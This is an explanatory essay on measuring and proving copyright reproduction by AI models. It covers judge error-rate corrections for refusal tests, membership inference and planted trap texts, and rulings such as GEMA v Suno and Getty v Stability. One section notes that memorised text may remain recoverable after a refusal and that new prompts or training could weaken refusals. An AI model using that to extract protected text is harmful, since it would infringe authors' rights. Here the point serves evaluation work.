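Automatic judging is accurate enough to compare models that behave very differently, but not to measure rare violations. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that the best of seven automatic judges recognised 95.9% of refusals and 94.2% of answers that weren't refusals. Suppose a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests. The judge will miss 4.1% of those refusals, so the measured failure rate will be about 5%, when the true rate is 1%.

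A tester can correct for this if she has measured the judge's error rates:

true refusal rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of refusals that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of other answers that it classifies correctly. In this example, the reported rate is 95%, and the formula corrects it to (0.95 + 0.942 − 1)/(0.959 + 0.942 − 1), or 99%. The correction is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers. Those rates came from XSTest, a set of prompts about safety, so a tester would have to measure them again on answers about copyright or confidential files.

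Another check is to use a second judge. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) ran paired tests that swapped the identities in a request and compared the refusals. Every difference above 20% appeared again with a different AI judge. Two judges can make the same mistake, so the researchers also had a person classify 1,540 answers.

The judge also needs the right question. *Which Words a Model Fears* counts an answer as a refusal if the model states that it won't comply, even if it then provides the content. That suits a study of how models phrase refusals, but it could hide wrongful outputs in a compliance test. The tester should ask separately whether the model refused and whether it gave the protected content:

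| | Gave the content | Did not give the content |
|---|---|---|
| Stated a refusal | Possible wrongful output | Refusal |
| Stated no refusal | Possible wrongful output | Summary, invented text or irrelevant reply |

If the request was permitted, an invented chapter isn't a success either, because the user didn't get the text she asked for. The judge should identify only what the answer contains. The answer key then determines whether the rule allowed it, so the judge doesn't have to guess the provenance fact.

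### "Did not output" and "cannot output"

A model that outputs no protected text during a test may still be able to output it. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) found that an answer can remain inside a model that refuses to give it, so memorised text may be recoverable after a refusal.

A model that never memorised a novel can get the same score as one that memorised it but always refuses to recite it. The two models carry different risks, because a new system prompt or further training could weaken the second model's refusals and let it recite the novel, even if the novel isn't in the new training data. A developer who claims that a model cannot recite the novel therefore needs evidence about what the model memorised, as well as a record of refusals. If the claim is only that the model did not recite it, the developer should state the test conditions and repeat the test whenever the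 model or its instructions change.

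## What audits and lawsuits can establish after release

A developer can consult the training data and usage records when testing a model, but an author who finds a chapter of her novel in a chatbot's answer usually has only the answer. To prove infringement, she has to show that she holds the copyright, that the model had access to the chapter, and that the answer is similar enough to count as a copy. Infringement is subject to strict liability, so she doesn't have to prove that the developer knew about the copying.

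| What she has to show | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Her rights in the chapter | Contracts, publication dates, registrations | The author and her publisher |
| Access in training | The training data and records of its sources | The developer |
| Access while answering | Logs of searches and fetched pages | The provider and, in part, the website |
| Similarity | The chapter, the prompt and the answer | The author for her own conversations, the provider for everyone else's |

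Similarity can also be evidence of access. If an answer matches 300 words of the chapter exactly, coincidence isn't a serious explanation, but a six-word match doesn't establish access. Even a long match doesn't show how the text reached the model. The developer may have bought the e-book, downloaded it from a pirate site or collected a blog that quoted it, and a court may treat these sources differently.

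### Evidence of what a model learned from

The simplest source is the developer's own disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the summary is meant to help rights holders enforce their rights. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the website domains that supplied the most text, not individual works. The author could learn that a developer scraped a site where her chapter appears, but not whether the chapter survived filtering. She also can't check that the summary is complete.

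A *membership test* tries to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The basic version measures how well the model predicts the text, which training on the text usually improves. In "Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" (2024), Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on open models with public training data, and most barely beat guessing. The training sets were huge and the models had gone through them only about once, so a typical text had little effect on a model's predictions.

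The results are also hard to interpret. Suppose a test flags 5% of the texts a model trained on and 1% of those it didn't. If the author starts with even odds, a flag raises the probability that the model trained on her chapter to 83%. If the false-alarm rate is actually 2%, the probability is only 71%. To measure that rate, she needs comparable texts that the model didn't train on. A newspaper might use articles published after the model's training ended, but the model could predict older articles better just because it trained on other papers' reports of the same events. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this problem usually prevents membership tests from proving that a model trained on someone's data.

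A publisher can avoid this problem by planting a text before the model is trained. She could write 1,000 random sentences of the same kind, pick one at random, hide it on her website and keep the other 999 private. After the model's release, she ranks the sentences by how well the model predicts them. If the model was never trained on the hidden sentence, every rank is equally likely, so the chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000. If she also draws a second sentence separately and hides it elsewhere, the chance that both come first by coincidence is 1 in a million.

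The model may not memorise the sentence. For "Copyright Traps for Large Language Models" (2024), Meeus and colleagues planted texts in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. With longer sequences repeated 1,000 times, the test ranked a planted sequence above an unplanted one about 75% of the time. Larger models memorise more, but developers routinely remove repeated text. The publisher also needs the probability the model assigns to each word, which many commercial services don't provide. Failing to detect the sentence is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use her site.

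For a chatbot that searches the web, a log of the pages it fetched is better evidence than any test of the model, because it connects a specific page to a specific answer. A website's server records may show that the provider's software visited, but not which question prompted the visit, and they show nothing if the chatbot used a stored copy. The provider holds the remaining records, which American courts can order it to disclose before trial. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. If copying happened once in a million conversations, a sample of that size would contain about 20 cases.

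### Six songs in Munich

The Munich Regional Court considered most of these questions in a dispute over Suno, an American service that generates music. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers and publishers, sued over six works, including "Forever Young" and "Rasputin". Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* describes the small number as a deliberate choice to limit the burden of evidence.

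Suno didn't dispute that it had trained on the songs, so GEMA didn't need a membership test. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says that Suno had admitted this before the lawsuit. To show similarity, GEMA's staff and lawyers gave the model each song's lyrics and title and a musical style. The dispute concerned only the music, and they specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that they needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 for "Big in Japan". The other songs took between 4 and 14.

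On 31 July 2026, the court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It compared the outputs with the training recordings and inferred that the model had memorised the songs, because the matches were too long and complex to be accidental. GEMA had given itself 176 chances to find a match, but this could make a coincidence at most 176 times as likely, so a chance of one in a billion would still be only about one in 5.7 million. The court reasonably rejected Suno's argument that GEMA's narrow prompts had caused the similarity, because lyrics may suggest a rhythm but don't contain a tune. A weaker point in the judgment is that the judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence.

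If only the last of the 176 attempts succeeded, the best estimate of the copying rate is 1 in 176, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 48. According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), GEMA lost one claim because of the number of attempts. The right to make a work "available to the public" covers access at a time of the user's choosing, and the court doubted that someone who might need 176 attempts had such access. GEMA won instead under a broader right of public communication.

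When the court considered harm to the market, it thought that even one copy in 176 prompts would have a significant effect, because the service had 2.21 million visitors in one month. This reasoning is loose because the rate applies to prompts like GEMA's, and most visitors probably don't enter the full lyrics of "Atemlos".

How Suno obtained the songs also counted against it. Suno had copied them from YouTube by getting around a "rolling cipher", which keeps changing the hidden address of each media file. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but only from sources the developer can lawfully access. The court held that this exception did not cover memorised songs, and that Suno's unlawful access was a separate reason the exception did not apply. As SKW Schwarz notes, the court also treated the circumvention as evidence of bad faith when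 it applied the fair use test to training in the United States.

According to PPC Land, Suno had the burden of showing where it got each recording and whether the source had restricted its use. If other courts follow this approach, it could help claimants more than a better membership test would, because often only the developers have the records. Claimants would still need enough evidence to bring a case.

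The court held Suno, not its users, responsible for the outputs because Suno had chosen the training data and the open-ended prompts didn't determine the music. It also ordered Suno to disclose the extent of its infringing acts and the resulting revenue for some of the works. That information may help GEMA calculate damages, but it comes too late to help a claimant who can't yet prove copying.

The judgment isn't final. The same court had used similar reasoning against OpenAI in November 2025. PwC's *LG München* describes how the court compared song lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and ruled out a chance match because the lyrics were long and complex. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that the OpenAI case is on appeal.

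### Whether the model itself is a copy

An English court reached a different conclusion about an image generator. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Early versions sometimes produced pictures with distorted Getty watermarks, which unintentionally served the same purpose as planted text. The watermarks were good evidence that the model had trained on Getty's pictures, but not that it could reproduce any particular one.

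Getty couldn't show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and during the trial it dropped its copyright claims about training and outputs. It still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy. In November 2025, the High Court rejected that argument because Stable Diffusion's weights didn't store copies of the images. Getty was due to challenge the decision in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

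The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the Munich and London rulings as directly contradictory. They do conflict in principle. The Munich court considered it enough that probabilities in the model could reproduce a song, and compared this to an MP3, which also discards some of the original recording. But the evidence also differed, since GEMA had recognisable versions of particular songs and Getty was no longer pursuing its claim about outputs. The Munich court also accepted that not all models memorise their training data.

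Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that American courts will probably take a functional approach, finding that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. On this view, a model that recites a novel after one plain request contains a copy, but a model that might produce it after a million elaborate prompts probably doesn't.

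"Atemlos" is a harder case because someone had to enter the simple prompt 176 times. A court would have to decide whether "straightforward" refers to the skill, the number of attempts or the cost. An automated program could easily make 176 attempts, but an ordinary listener would probably give up much sooner.

Another objection is that a test based on extraction could make the status of unchanged weights depend on the software around them. If a developer adds a filter that blocks a memorised novel, users can no longer extract it easily, but the weights are the same, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the filter. Cooper and James Grimmelmann had earlier argued in "The Files are in the Computer" (2025) that memorisation happens during training and that a model which has memorised a work is a copy of it. A court that took this view would ask what the weights can reproduce,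 regardless of any filter.

By Suno's argument, if weights contain only learned patterns, they shouldn't count as a copy of a work just because it is easy to extract. Lemley and Cooper answer that successful extraction is evidence that the weights encode the work in some form. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, as disclosed in the article, but wasn't working for any client as of July 2026. He and Cooper call the result they predict unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. American courts haven't yet decided whether weights from which a work can be extracted are a copy of it.

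### Which outputs to judge

Even with access to a model, the parties may disagree about which outputs matter. In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics used to train Claude. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge said that "mash-up" lyrics generated by AI might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing that month, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports.

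If half the outputs in a sample are exact lyrics and half are new songs with a few familiar phrases, an average similarity score describes neither group accurately. The publishers would need to show how often each kind of output occurs, and the court might find that only one kind infringes.

When a chatbot's answer matches an article, it also matters how the chatbot produced it. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) discusses ANI v OpenAI, in which Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court gave the first Indian decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. Its headline contrasts memory with retrieval and calls the outcome a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. If the chatbot has web search, a matching answer doesn't prove memorisation, because the chatbot may have retrieved the article. A claimant can repeat the request with search turned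 off, or ask the court to order disclosure of the log.

### Answers built from retrieved articles

The EU's Court of Justice is considering retrieval in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites and claims that Google's chatbot Gemini used its articles without permission. It relies on an EU right that protects press publishers against certain online uses of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

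Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers two factors:

1. *Access.* Did the chatbot reach the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall?
2. *Expression.* Does the answer only report the facts, or does it reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original?

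Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that Gemini can infringe in either of two ways. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who make articles freely accessible implicitly license chatbots to reuse them, so a provider couldn't defend a close retelling on the grounds that the article had no paywall. Paraphrasing an article doesn't automatically avoid infringement either.

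A provider is well placed to apply this test. Its systems can record how they reached a page, and software can compare the answer with the article before the user sees it. Deciding whether the reader still needs the original takes judgement, but it doesn't require a search for an unknown copyright owner. An outsider can also compare the texts, but may need the provider's log to establish access.

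Like Company's only example shows how hard it can be to prove infringement from a model's output. An unknown user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a Hungarian singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. The article mentioned no pool, and a box-shaped one of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Rijo reports that Szpunar thinks the answer probably doesn't meet the test for infringement. The answer shared the article's subject, which the user had supplied, but much of the rest was made up.

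At the hearing in March, Google's lawyer Albrecht Conrad accepted that a statistical system can't completely rule out reproducing existing text, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced a specific article, according to Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*. Both statements can be true, because evidence that a model sometimes memorises text doesn't establish that it memorised a particular article, still less that it reproduced it for someone.

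In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar wrote that Gemini had "presumably" used Like Company's articles to answer users, but that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on them. He therefore advised the court not to answer the questions about training. He added that EU law generally permits training on protected works under the text and data mining exception.

He also proposed holding a provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. The opinion doesn't bind the judges. Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026.

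### Checking commitments under the EU code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also includes measures against infringing outputs. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or warn users in the documentation if the model is open source. They must also give rights holders a contact for complaints.

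Anyone can read the terms or send a complaint, but the safeguards are much harder to check because the code specifies no maximum rate of copying and no standard set of test requests. An author who gets her chapter from a model once in 10,000 attempts has found a copy, but the provider could still argue that its safeguards were proportionate. If she gets no copy in 10,000 independent attempts, the true rate for those requests could still be as high as 0.03%. She would also have to test other companies' products built on the model, because the commitment covers models that a signatory supplies to others.

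A regulator can establish more, because the AI Act lets the European Commission request a provider's documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate the model. Officials could then check what a filter blocks, how current its index is and how many complaints proved correct. They would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

Signing the code doesn't protect a provider from a copyright claim. Morrison Foerster notes that the Munich court made this point: under the code's own terms, adherence doesn't amount to compliance with copyright law. Good safeguards could matter more if the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's standard for responsibility. To show that its safeguards were effective, a provider might then have to disclose how often they fail, which outsiders can't work out from their own conversations with the model.
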